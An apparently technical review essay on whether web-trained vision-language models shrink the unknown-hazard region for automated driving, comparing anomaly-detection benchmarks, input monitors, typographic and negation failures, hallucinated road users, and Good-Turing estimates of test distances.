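The table compares each method with the language-free method that has the highest AUPR in the same study. The first figure is the AUPR and the second is the false-alarm rate, both in percent. For Clipomaly, the comparison covers only methods that did not train on extra images of anomalies.

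| Benchmark | With language | Best without language |
|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | Clipomaly: 84.7 / 14.9 | UNO: 82.4 / 9.2 |
| SMIYC, anomaly track | Clipomaly: 92.2 / 8.8 | UNO: 96.1 / 2.3 |
| RoadAnomaly | VL-Anomaly: 79.2 / 12.9 | JSRNet: 94.4 / 9.2 |
| SMIYC, anomaly track | VL-Anomaly: 95.1 / 3.5 | ODIN: 91.5 / 3.6 |
| SMIYC, obstacle track | VL-Anomaly: 91.0 / 0.6 | Mask2Anomaly: 93.3 / 0.2 |
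| Fishyscapes Static | VL-Anomaly: 90.7 / 2.3 | PEBAL: 92.4 / 1.7 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | VL-Anomaly: 69.5 / 8.4 | SynBoost: 72.6 / 18.8 |

The method with language has the higher AUPR in only two of the seven rows. Small differences in AUPR mean little. On SMIYC's anomaly track, Reichard and colleagues submitted results for 100 hidden test images, but He and colleagues had the correct answers for only ten validation images, so a single image can noticeably change their result. A method can also do well on one benchmark and poorly on another. JSRNet has an AUPR of 94.4% on RoadAnomaly and 33.6% on SMIYC's anomaly track.

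VL-Anomaly builds on Mask2Anomaly, so comparing the two better isolates the effect of language. The largest gain was on Lost & Found, where AUPR rose from 46.0% to 69.5%, but the false-alarm rate also rose, from 4.4% to 8.4%. The highest-scoring pixels were therefore more often real anomalies, but the hardest anomalies became more difficult to separate from the background. That could be a good tradeoff for a car because it needs a strict threshold anyway.

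However, the gain nearly disappears when measured per object instead of per pixel. On SMIYC's anomaly track, pixel-level AUPR rose from 88.7% to 95.1%, but the object-level F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose only from 48.6% to 48.7%.

Generative VLMs can also point out unusual objects without training on anomalies. Sinhamahapatra, Bose and colleagues (2025) built zPROD on this idea in *Zero-Shot Open-Vocabulary OOD Object Detection and Grounding using Vision Language Models*. They report that it outperformed supervised models on RoadAnomaly and RoadObstacle and roughly matched them on part of Fishyscapes. If this holds up, developers could get competitive anomaly detection without collecting examples of anomalies, which would be useful even where accuracy is no higher.

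### Predicting what a collision would do

A car that has found an unknown object still needs to decide how to treat it. *VOLA* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict two properties of every pixel instead of a name. Drivability has seven ranks, from "no valid place to drive" to the car's own lane. Vulnerability has five ranks for how serious contact would be: 0 where there is nothing to hit, 1 for light obstacles and roadside structures, 2 for heavy structures such as walls, 3 for cars and other vehicles that protect their occupants, and 4 for pedestrians, cyclists and animals.

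VOLA uses the generative VLM Qwen3.5 without generating text. The VLM divides the image into cells of 32 by 32 pixels, and VOLA takes the VLM's internal vector for each cell from layer 19 of 32. A small decoder combines these vectors with details from the original image to produce the two maps. Zhang and colleagues trained VOLA and four conventional segmenters on the same 3,752 frames from CARLA, a driving simulator, with the same labels.

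All five models were then tested on real SMIYC images of things that were not in the simulator's training data, such as horses and excavators. The table gives the share of anomalous pixels with the correct result. The best conventional model differs from row to row.

| On the anomalous pixels | VOLA | Best conventional segmenter |
|---|---|---|
| Light obstacles given the right rank | 38.3% | 25.8% |
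| Vehicles given the right rank | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| People and animals given the right rank | 77.5% | 69.6% |
| Average over the three ranks | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Marked as not drivable | 98.6% | 99.4% |

The last row matters most for a car that only has to decide whether to brake. All five models, including the four without vision-language pretraining, marked nearly all anomalous pixels as places not to drive. VOLA's advantage is in judging how bad a collision would be. This could lower the harm $h_s$ in the risk formula, for instance when the car can't stop in time and has to choose between hitting a cardboard box and swerving into a cyclist. It would barely reduce $p_s$, the probability of hazardous behaviour, if a conventional segmenter already finds the object.

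The drivability results don't measure false alarms, because SMIYC labels only the anomalies. A model that marked the entire image as not drivable would score 100%. VOLA evidently doesn't do this, since it also produced the best drivability maps of ordinary Cityscapes streets, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how often it mistakenly detects an obstacle on an empty road.

The comparison also does not show that language caused the gain. The conventional segmenters had learned from ImageNet, while Qwen3.5 is much newer and was trained on web-scale data. The simulator labels did not include horses or excavators, but Qwen3.5 had almost certainly seen both in training.

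Web-scale pretraining alone was not enough, however. Zhang and colleagues also gave existing vision-language segmenters a description of each rank, without training them on the attributes. The best, LISA, marked 69.4% of the anomalous SMIYC pixels as not drivable. CorrCLIP, which is based on CLIP, marked only 1.4%, so a planner that relied on its map would have treated almost every obstacle as drivable.

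### Road users in rain, fog and glare

A hazard can also be an ordinary car that the detector misses in glare. PeSOTIF, a dataset made for research on ISO 21448, contains 1,126 frames of difficult scenes. In some, rain, snow, fog or light reduces visibility. In others, researchers added disturbances such as artificial glare to real images. Another group shows objects ranging from common vehicles to unusual sights such as overturned trucks.

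Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection*, tested ten generative VLMs on PeSOTIF without fine-tuning. They shrank each image to fit within 800 by 600 pixels, drew rulers along the top and left edges, and asked each VLM for the class and coordinates of every object. They compared the VLMs with YOLOv5, an established older detector, and RT-DETRv4, a recent one.

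In the natural scenes, the leading VLMs exceeded YOLOv5's recall by over 25%. With the handmade disturbances, YOLOv5 had higher average precision than any VLM. VLMs may do well in natural rain and fog because the web has many such photographs and few with artificial glare, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

The VLMs' gain looks smaller when compared with RT-DETRv4, the newer detector. RT-DETRv4 closely matched the leading VLMs in the natural scenes, where only Gemini 3 found more objects, and it had the best recall with the handmade disturbances. A developer could therefore get much of the improvement over YOLOv5 from a newer conventional detector. However, RT-DETRv4 isn't a clear example of a detector built without large-scale pretraining, because it uses vision foundation models, according to its paper's title.

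The table shows the published overall scores. In the first column, a box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The second column shows the average result over increasingly strict overlap thresholds, up to 95%.

| Model | Average precision, 50% overlap | Average precision, 50–95% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, with rulers | 0.695 | 0.407 |
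| Gemini 3, without rulers | 0.525 | 0.307 |
| Doubao, with rulers | 0.535 | 0.243 |
| Doubao, without rulers | 0.391 | 0.145 |
| RT-DETRv4 | between 0.525 and 0.695 | 0.420 |

The range for RT-DETRv4 comes from its rank, which is below Gemini 3 with the rulers and above Gemini 3 without them. Drawing rulers takes little effort, and a carmaker could do it too. But adding a few tick marks changed Gemini 3's result by 0.17, which shows that the ranking depends heavily on how one prompts the model.

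The prompt may also lower the VLMs' scores. It specifies coordinates to two decimal places, which means steps of 8 pixels across an image 800 pixels wide. In the shrunken image, the sofa 80 metres ahead measures about 17 by 8 pixels. Even if a VLM located it perfectly, rounding could reduce the overlap to 39%, and the test would count the box as wrong.

The prompt allows only eleven classes, from cars and pedestrians to traffic cones, which is a larger limitation for studying unknown hazards. A sofa fits none of these classes, so the test measures how well the models find listed road users in difficult conditions. Better detection in these conditions can still lower the unknown-unsafe rate if the developer has not identified them, but it does not show whether the models can find unlisted objects.

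Zhou and colleagues do not report how many false boxes each model drew. Gemini 3's average precision suggests that it did not fill the image with boxes, but that score doesn't measure how often it would report a pedestrian on an empty road. They also didn't prompt the models for confidence scores, which a developer would need to set a threshold that makes false boxes rarer. They give no running times and say only in general terms that VLMs are too slow for automated driving. All ten VLMs date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be faster and more accurate.

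### Alarms for the whole image

An input monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the detector's training data, without changing the detector. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) builds such monitors from four families of pretrained image encoders: CLIP and Grounding DINO, which were trained on images with text, and DINO and DINOv2, which were trained on images alone. The monitors use no text when they run.

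The encoder turns each Cityscapes training image into a vector, and the monitor learns how densely these vectors fill each part of the space. One way to do this is a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Another is a normalising flow, a neural network $g$ that transforms the vectors so that they follow one standard bell curve. The log-density of a new image with vector $f$ is then

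$$
\log p(f)=\log \mathcal N\bigl(g(f);0,I\bigr)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial f}\right| ,
$$

where the second term corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space around $f$. If the density is low, the monitor raises an alarm.

Keser and colleagues treat ordinary images as the positive class, so FPR95 is again, as for the CLIP detectors, the share of unusual images that pass as ordinary when 95% of ordinary images pass. The table gives the lowest published FPR95 for each kind of encoder.

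| What differs from the training images | Trained with text | Trained on images alone |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 16% | 30% |
| Objects painted in by a generative program | 2% | 59% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 52% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% | 9% |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% | 33% |
| Artificial raindrops on the lens | 0% | 0% |
| Real fog | 4% | 35% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% |
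| Real rain | 22% | 52% |
| Real snow | 3% | 28% |

The encoders trained with text did better than the others on nine of the ten changes and equally well on the tenth. Among the changes in weather and light, both kinds of encoder had the most trouble with light fog and real rain. Dense fog was easy to recognise, but a driver would notice that too. Even the best monitor failed to flag more than a third of the images with light fog that already weakens the detector.

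These encoders also differ in architecture and training data, so text may not be the cause. Grounding DINO, which has most of the best results, was also trained to draw boxes around objects. Keser and colleagues provide a closer comparison between two versions of ResNet-50, one from CLIP and one trained on ImageNet. With a Gaussian mixture, the CLIP version missed 36% of the images with real obstacles, while the ImageNet version missed 62%. But the CLIP version missed more of the images with dense fog (47%, compared with 28% for the ImageNet version) and raindrops (43%, compared with 23%).

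For this architecture, web-scale pretraining made the monitor better with unfamiliar objects but worse with bad weather, which is the kind of trade-off the relocation claim describes. The trade-off is not universal, because Grounding DINO's encoder did better than its ImageNet counterpart on all four changes in this comparison.

The preprint of *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* also includes results for images that differ from Cityscapes in place and weather as well as in objects, which makes the task easier. On SMIYC's obstacle track and on street scenes from India, most encoders had an FPR95 at or near zero, including DINOv2, which was trained without text. A monitor that flags every Indian street as unusual would be of little use for detecting a hazard on one of them, such as a cow.

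Keser and colleagues tested whether the alarm predicts errors by running segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes on the Indian images. One network's score, which measures how well its regions match the true ones, rose from 43.6% to 49.4% when they kept only the quarter of images that the monitor rated most familiar. The alarm therefore predicts errors to some extent, but a car using this cutoff could not rely on the network for three quarters of its images, and the network would still make many mistakes on the rest.

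### From a test image to a moving car

At 100 km/h a car travels 28 metres per second. If it brakes at 7 m/s², which is reasonable on a dry road, it needs 55 metres to stop. To stop before a sofa 80 metres ahead, it must detect the sofa and decide to brake within 25 metres. Many systems would wait for more than one image before braking hard, so the table also shows how far the car travels while a program processes three images in a row.

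| Program | Time per image | Distance for one image | Distance for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 0.12 s | 3 m | 10 m |
| VL-Anomaly | 0.15 s | 4 m | 12 m |
| Fine-tuned generative VLMs | 0.59 s | 16 m | 49 m |

The first two times come from He and colleagues, who measured them on a desktop graphics card. A car's computer may be faster or slower. The third, 0.59 seconds, comes from *DriveSOTIF* by Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned generative VLMs to answer questions about risks in PeSOTIF images. They call this real-time performance. That may be fast enough for questions about the general situation, but the car would travel 49 metres closer to the sofa while the model processed three images, and would then be too close to stop.

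On a wet road, a car braking at 5 m/s² needs 77 of the 80 metres to stop, so it would have to find the sofa from farther away. At 120 metres, the sofa is only about 28 pixels wide, less than a single cell of VOLA's grid.

Designers often pair slow VLMs with a faster system. According to *VLM-CASE* (2026), the VLM typically makes high-level decisions, such as the desired speed and following distance, while a conventional controller does the driving. This can help with hazards that develop slowly, such as fog ahead, but the faster system would still have to notice a sofa in the road in time without the VLM. *VLM-CASE* adds that none of these designs has a safety guarantee built into its structure.

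Video could improve detection a lot or hardly at all, and the benchmarks can't show which because they score each image separately. Suppose a detector misses the sofa in 30% of images that contain one. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a sofa three times in a row is under 3%. But if the detector misses a sofa because it is lying upside down, it will probably miss it in every image until the car is very close, and the chance stays near 30%.

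The choice of obstacles also matters. Half of the RoadAnomaly pictures show animals, according to Reichard and colleagues, and all of the pictures come from the internet, where people post things they find remarkable. Web-trained models should do well on such pictures and may have seen some of them in training. These obstacles can still represent unknown ones if the developer had not prepared for them, but how often they appear in a benchmark is unrelated to $r_s$, how often vehicles meet them.

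All these scores measure a program's output for an image, not what a car then does. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that VOLA does not yet act on its predictions. A better detector can prevent hazardous events only if the planner uses its output in time and the improvement outweighs the false alarms.

That last condition is very strict. Suppose vehicles meet an unlisted obstacle once per million km, and a new detector raises the share that they notice in time from 60% to 75%. If every miss leads to a hazardous event, the detector prevents 0.15 hazardous events per million km. At an average of 50 km/h and ten images per second, a million km produces 720 million images. One extra case of needless hard braking per 4.8 billion images would cancel the gain if it did as much harm as a miss. Even if a miss does five times as much harm, the limit is about one per billion images, and PeSOTIF, with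 1,126 images, is far too small to measure a rate that low.

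## What new failures does a vision-language model bring?

The road tests mostly measured how many objects web-trained models find. These models can also fail in ways that the detectors they replace did not, and the relocation claim depends on how often that happens. The failures below come from the link between images and language, so a detector with a fixed class list and no text encoder has them in a milder form or not at all.

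### Words in the picture

If a heavy crate of plastic bags falls off a lorry with "PLASTIC BAGS" printed on its side, a CLIP-based detector with "plastic bag" in its query set may give the crate that label. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) explains that, because of CLIP's shared space, readable words in a picture can activate text-like features in the image encoder, which compete with the object's appearance for the similarity score. SigLIP, a later model with a different training objective, has the same weakness.

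Pretraining probably encourages this, because web pictures of packages, shop fronts and book covers often have captions that repeat the printed words. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022), CLIP had to match ImageNet photographs with pictures of written class names. It chose the right name for 10.6% of the photographs, compared with 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 names.

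Text in an image can mislead a vision-language model when it conflicts with the object, although lettering on the road often helps, since "TAXI" usually appears on a taxi. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP with the Stroop test from psychology, in which the word "red" may appear in blue letters and the task is to name the colour of the letters. CLIP gave the written colour for 81.1% of the images and the colour of the letters for 16.7%. Ordinary objects are easier, because their shape gives the model more information. In *What Remains OOD?* (2026), most of the CLIP variants recognised the intended concept in 82% to 88% of images with conflicting text.

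*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes a fix that needs no labelled examples. It finds the attention heads (small processing units inside the image encoder) that make the model respond to text, and suppresses them while the model runs. A car using this fix would need another component to read signs such as "ROAD CLOSED".

### Queries with "no" and "without"

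CLIP handles negated queries badly, including ones like "road without obstacle" that a developer might use to check whether the lane is clear. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) gave CLIP models an image and four descriptions that differed in what they affirmed or denied, and asked them to pick the correct one. On images from VOC2007, which has 20 object classes, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right description was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was a denial.

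Guessing would give 25%, so CLIP's lower score means something biases it towards the wrong answer. CLIP matches a picture of a cat more closely with "This image does not include a cat" than with "This image does not include a dog", because the first caption mentions a cat. Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias, and found that larger and newer encoders were no better. One likely cause is that negation occurs in at most 0.7% of pretraining captions, according to *Not Just What's There* (2026).

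Open-vocabulary detectors have a related problem with negated queries. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) shows detectors drawing a box around the query's main subject even when nothing in the image fits the whole phrase. Its proposed fix removes many of these boxes but still fails on phrases such as "not beside any men in suits".

The most successful repair for CLIP so far avoids negation altogether. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, use a small text model to split each description into an affirmed and a denied part. For "a kitchen with no toaster", CLIP matches "a kitchen", and the program then lowers the score if there is evidence of a toaster. If a description contains only denials, the program measures the evidence $e_o$ for each denied object $o$ and reflects the strongest around a reference value $c$:

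$$
R = 2c-\max_o e_o .
$$

This method raised the accuracy of SigLIP 2, a 2025 model, from 25.1% to 84.8% on four-way questions about COCO images. For that result, the method used the competing answers to set the scale. When each answer was scored separately, one version of CLIP reached 74.6% instead of 82.4%.

Neither half of the method helps much with descriptions of a clear lane. The affirmed part of "road without obstacle" is "road", which also fits a road with a sofa on it. The correction for the denied object would have to distinguish the clear road from the blocked one, but in Pokhrel and colleagues' breakdown for OpenAI's CLIP, it added only 0.6 points on COCO and nothing on VOC2007. "No obstacle" has no affirmed part, and the program recognises only COCO's 80 classes as denied objects. "Obstacle" isn't one of them, so the original CLIP score doesn't change.

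Adding the word wouldn't fix the deeper problem that weak evidence of presence doesn't prove absence. Suppose $c$ is 0.25. A clearly visible sofa with evidence of 0.29 gives "no sofa" a score of 0.21, and an empty road with evidence of 0.20 gives it 0.30. A sofa in the dark might produce evidence of only 0.21, so "no sofa" would score 0.29, almost as high as on the empty road.

Developers can avoid the language problem by not using negated queries. Conventional detectors already work this way, since they report what they find and the planner treats everything else as free. The sofa in the dark is still a danger with either approach.

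### Results that depend on the wording

For some detectors, such as Grounding DINO, replacing a phrase with a synonym can change the result a great deal. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026) tested 263 images and found that the closeness of phrases' text vectors explained only 34% of the differences in results, so a developer can't identify safe synonyms from the text encoder alone.

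A natural fix is to query the model with several phrases and combine the results. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* reports that this made results worse. Thakur and Singhal found that it helped in several settings, but none of the four methods they tested for combining results was best for every detector and dataset. One method scores each box by averaging its mean confidence and the share of phrases that produced it, and drops boxes produced by fewer than a quarter of the phrases. With six phrases, this method would drop an object detected with only one of them, even if that detection was correct.

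A generative model's answers depend on how the user words the question. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested 25 video models on 1,709 dashcam clips of collisions, near misses and other unusual events. A language model marked a response correct if it described the same event as the reference description, with the right cause and road users. On a sample, its judgements closely matched those of human judges.

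| What the model had to do | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Say what is unusual | 20.0% | 32.4% |
| Say what is dangerous | 36.9% | 35.3% |
| Describe the clip in detail | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Say whether anything is unusual or dangerous, and explain | 46.5% | 39.6% |
| Find a corner case, given a definition and examples | 39.2% | 35.0% |

These were the two best models, and newer ones may do better. Most of the 25 models did worst when asked for a plain description, which is the task closest to normal driving because nobody tells the model that something is wrong. When asked whether anything was unusual or dangerous, GPT-5 answered yes for 97.8% of the clips. Every clip contained such an event, so a program that always answers yes would score 100%, and GPT-5's score isn't evidence of good detection. In more than half of the clips, GPT-5 gave the right answer without explaining it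 correctly.

Wording is easier to control in a car than in a chatbot, because the developer chooses the queries and can finalise them before release. The car then depends on the same phrases on every trip, and the developer can test them. But changing a word later can alter the car's behaviour as much as changing the software, so it needs the same tests.

### Invented and overlooked road users

A generative VLM writes its answer piece by piece, basing each piece on the image and on what usually comes next in similar text. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) describes driving models that relied on these text patterns and answered without carefully inspecting the image. A model that does this can fluently describe something that isn't there.

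*BetterCheck* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel et al., 2025) asked three VLMs to describe 500 street images from Waymo's public dataset. LLaVA often added fire hydrants and parking meters that weren't there. GPT-4o got 99.6% of its sentences right, but its descriptions left out 22% of the labelled vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, a recall of 78%. Recall was 56% for LLaVA and 26% for MiniCPM-V. MiniCPM-V tends to write long sentences, and the study discarded those over 50 characters, which may explain part of its low recall.

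In a follow-up from the same research group, VLMs also missed more objects than they invented. In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) gave three VLMs 1,000 daytime images from Boston and prompted them to list all cars, pedestrians, traffic lights and other relevant objects on the road.

| Model | Images with a fully correct list | Objects invented | Objects overlooked |
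|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 154 | 2,123 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 28.7% | 252 | 1,591 |
| LLaVA | 7.8% | 1,418 | 2,862 |

The count is strict, since a model that reports seven of nine cars in a queue is counted as overlooking two, even though the planner might brake the same way. Neither study ran a conventional detector on the same images, so they don't show that VLMs overlook more than conventional detectors do. The models tested are also at least a year old.

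*VLADriveBench* (2026) examines driving models that write out their reasoning and then choose an action. With a pedestrian in the car's lane, the hallucination rate was between 50% and 72% for ORION, depending on the distance, and between 17% and 19% for Alpamayo 1.5. When a stopped car blocked the lane, Alpamayo's rate was zero at the distances with results. Many of its errors in other scenes concerned real vehicles, such as a report that a parked car was overtaking. Such errors are hard to catch by checking whether the object exists.

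Some repairs change how the model chooses its words to give the image more weight. Manalu and colleagues tried three such methods on a small video model, and the best raised average accuracy from 8.6% to 9.8%. Other repairs compare the answer with outside information. *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions detailed maps, traffic rules and earlier sensor data. The car could use a map to detect an invented traffic light. Maps don't show pedestrians, so to detect an invented one the car could use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and would register nothing where the model reported a person.

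### When perception and its monitor fail together

A monitor can compensate for many of the perception model's errors if it doesn't make the same ones. Suppose the perception model and the monitor each miss 1 in 100 unexpected objects. If the misses are independent, both miss the same object in 1 in 10,000 cases. If half of the perception model's misses have a cause that also makes the monitor miss the object, both miss it in at least 1 in 200 cases, or at least 50 times as often.

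Even a small dependence matters. If each component misses a share $p$ of the objects and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, both miss the same object with probability

$$
P(\text{both miss}) = p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).
$$

With $p=0.01$, a correlation of 0.01 doubles the rate of joint misses to about 1 in 5,000, and a correlation of 0.05 raises it to about 1 in 1,700. When half of the misses are shared, the correlation is about 0.49.

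The lettering on the crate can make both the detector and its monitor fail. If the words "PLASTIC BAGS" raise the crate's similarity to "plastic bag", the detector chooses the wrong label. A monitor such as MCM uses the same encoder and raises an alarm only when no class stands out, so it raises none here because "plastic bag" stands out clearly.

Giving the monitor a different web-trained encoder may not help enough, because the same concepts tended to be rare in all the web datasets that Udandarao and colleagues compared. None of the driving studies above measures how often two VLMs miss the same road user, so the number of blind spots two such encoders share is an open question.

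The nearest evidence comes from models that check text. BetterCheck (Mahawatta Dona et al.) had each VLM describe an image three times and then check whether each sentence agreed with the other descriptions. GPT-4o approved 59% of its own wrong sentences and LLaVA 75%, though GPT-4o's figure rests on few cases because few of its sentences were wrong. The check compared the descriptions with each other and not with the image, so an error that recurred in several descriptions could pass. An overlooked pedestrian was even harder to catch, because there was no sentence about the pedestrian to check.

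In the follow-up, GPT-4o checked LLaVA's lists of objects in the same way. It approved only 5 of 310 wrong lists, but also only 57 of 690 correct ones. (The number of correct lists is far higher than in the table above, so this experiment must have counted errors differently.) Rejecting 92% of correct lists would make it useless as a monitor in traffic. GPT-4o also had only LLaVA's texts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second model looking at the road would have detected what LLaVA missed.

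Agreement between several queries to one detector can mislead in the same way. Thakur and Singhal warn that two phrases may produce the same result because both miss the object, so they recommend reporting the share of objects found alongside the agreement.

A weaker monitor can therefore be the better choice if its errors differ from perception's. In the input-monitoring benchmark by Keser and colleagues, the best text-trained encoder missed 16% of images with real obstacles, and the best encoder trained on images alone missed 30%. Suppose perception uses a text-trained encoder. If the image-only monitor's misses are independent of perception's, it fails to flag 30% of the objects that perception misses. The text-trained monitor does better only if it misses less than 30% of those objects, and we can't tell whether it does from its overall miss rate of 16%. Both monitors also depend on the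 camera, so glare could make either one fail at the same time as perception. Lidar or radar would be more independent, and neither can read the lettering on a crate.

### Is the exchange worth it?

Defenders of web-trained models can reply that every new component adds failures and that several of these are now well known. Once developers identify a failure, it leaves the unknown region and they can test for it.

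This reply is strongest for failures that a developer can list systematically. With 30 words in the query set, a team could generate test images for all 870 ways to pair an object from the list with the name of a different one. It could also test every query in several wordings and ban negated queries. These measures don't cover unlisted objects such as the crate, but they let the team address much of a vague danger with a finite test plan.

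The reply is weaker for invented road users, overlooked road users and shared blind spots. A developer may know that two encoders share some blind spots without knowing any scenario in which both fail, so those scenarios are still in area 3.

Web-trained models can also remove old failures. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, compared using CLIP's image encoder with text queries to using it with a classifier trained on image vectors for fixed classes. The text queries had more trouble with ambiguous words, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. But they were more robust to spurious correlations, such as a background that often appears with one class in the training data. Text queries therefore shift some failures from backgrounds to wording, which could benefit a car if misleading backgrounds are more common on its roads than ambiguous queries.

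Whether replacing old failures with new ones improves safety depends on how often vehicles meet the conditions for the new failures, how often those failures lead to hazardous behaviour, and how many old failures disappear. Doubling one of these rates can reverse the result. In the earlier example, a better detector prevents 0.15 hazardous events per million km. Suppose vehicles meet misleading lettering once every 100 km, or 10,000 times per million km. If one encounter in 100,000 causes hazardous behaviour, the new model adds 0.1 events per million km, and the total falls by 0.05. If one in 50,000 does, the model adds 0.2, and the total rises by 0.05.

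If the developer identified the lettering problem before release but didn't fix it, the unknown-unsafe rate falls by the full 0.15 in both cases, because the added events come from a known scenario. In the second case, the car becomes more dangerous even though its unknown region shrinks. An assessor therefore needs the rate of hazardous events from known causes as well. If the safety argument relies on a monitor, the assessor also needs the monitor's detection rate, measured on the objects that perception missed.

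## How could an assessor measure a change in the unknown region?

To find out whether a web-trained model removes more failures than it adds, an assessor has to count failures in the vehicle function with and without the model. A fair comparison requires equal effort to identify scenarios beforehand, and both versions must drive the same distance on the same kinds of road, in the same weather and at the same times of day. The assessor records every hazardous perception failure, meaning a miss, wrong label or false detection that would make the car brake without cause or fail to brake, and then sorts the failures into types, such as "furniture in the lane" or "picture of a person on a vehicle".

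The failure types stand in for ISO 21448's scenarios. A type becomes known once it has occurred on a test drive and an engineer has recorded it. The unknown-unsafe rate after the drive therefore comes from types that have not occurred yet. An assessor cannot count those types directly but can estimate the rate from the failures that did occur.

### Estimating what has not happened yet

*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) introduces the Good-Turing estimate with the example of a traveller who has seen zebras six times, elephants three times and a lion once. The estimated probability that the next animal belongs to a new species is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of sightings, here 1/10.

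The traveller can leave out one sighting at a time and check whether its species appears among the other nine. Without the lion, no other lion remains, so it would have been a new species, whereas leaving out any zebra still leaves five others. Only one of the ten sightings would have been new given the rest, which suggests a probability of about one in ten that the next sighting will be a new species.

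For a car, let $p_x$ be the probability that a failure is of type $x$. The missing mass $M_n$ is the total probability of all types that have not occurred in $n$ failures. If $f_1$ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once, the estimate is $G_n=f_1/n$. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, trace its properties to one identity:

$$
\mathbb E[G_n]=\sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}=\mathbb E[M_{n-1}] .
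$$

On average, the estimate is therefore exactly right for a sample with one failure fewer, which makes almost no difference when there are hundreds.

The missing mass is a share of failures, but the shrinkage claim is about a rate per kilometre. If the car has driven $L$ km, it fails $n/L$ times per km, and multiplying this by $f_1/n$ gives

$$
\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{L}\cdot\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{f_1}{L} .
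$$

The total number of failures cancels out, so the assessor needs only the distance and $f_1$, the number of failure types seen once. The assessor leaves out of $f_1$ any type the developer had listed before the drive.

### Twelve against nine

In an invented example, each system drives a million km.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous perception failures | 400 | 150 |
| Types seen exactly once | 12 | 9 |
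| Estimated share of failures that are of unseen types | 3% | 6% |
| Estimated failures of unseen types per million km | 12 | 9 |

With the new system, the unseen share of failures has doubled, but the rate of unseen failures has fallen by a quarter. The share rose because the system removed most of the frequent failures but a smaller proportion of the rare ones. Only the rate matters for the shrinkage claim, because a passenger is no worse off when the same number of surprises makes up a larger share of a smaller total.

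The fall from 12 to 9 could easily be chance. If both systems had the same underlying rate, each of the 21 types seen once would be equally likely to turn up in either drive. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 9 would then be about 0.66, the same as for heads and tails in 21 coin tosses. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old one is 0.28 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 70% to a near doubling.

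Even this interval is too narrow, because it omits another source of error in estimating the true remaining rate. If $f_2$ types have occurred exactly twice, the standard error is about $\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}/L$. With ten such types, the old system's estimate would be 12 ± 5.7 per million km, compared with 12 ± 3.5 for an ordinary count. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) derives confidence intervals for such estimates.

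The drop from 400 failures to 150 is far too large to be due to chance, so the new system is clearly better on the types that recur. The assessor could report that with confidence but could not say whether the unknown region had changed.

Testing the relocation claim requires comparing the failure types themselves, and chance can distort that comparison. A failure type that occurs once per million km on average has a 37% probability of not occurring at all in a given million km. If the old system drove a second million km, some of its rare types would seem to have disappeared and others would seem to be new. An assessor who compares lists from separate drives will therefore find apparent relocation even between two identical cars. One remedy is to compare two drives by the old system first, to see how much the lists differ by chance.

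### How far the cars have to drive

Suppose the old system has one hazardous event per million km from types that were not on the developer's list before the test, and the new system has half as many. After equal distances, a share $q=1/3$ of all such events should come from the new system, compared with one half if nothing had changed. To detect this with 80% probability, while accepting a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists, the assessor needs about

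$$
N=\left(\frac{1.96\times\tfrac12+0.84\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{\tfrac12-q}\right)^2\approx 68
$$

events in all. The two systems together produce 1.5 events for every million km that each of them drives, so each has to drive about 45 million km. A hundred cars that drive ten hours a day at an average of 50 km/h would need two and a half years per system. If the new system lowers the rate by only a quarter, the number of events rises to about 380 and the distance to nearly 220 million km per system.

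This calculation uses a list that the developer fixed before the test, so the rate stays constant. The Good-Turing rate $f_1/L$, by contrast, falls during a test as more types become known, so its values for two systems are comparable only after both have driven the same distance.

Showing that a system meets an absolute target is a different task. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) uses the 2016 US rate for human drivers, one fatality per 85 million miles, as an example. To be 95% sure that an automated car with one occupant is at least as good, a developer would need 255 million miles (410 million km) without a fatality, three times the target interval. The requirement rises to 403 million miles after one fatality and 535 million after two.

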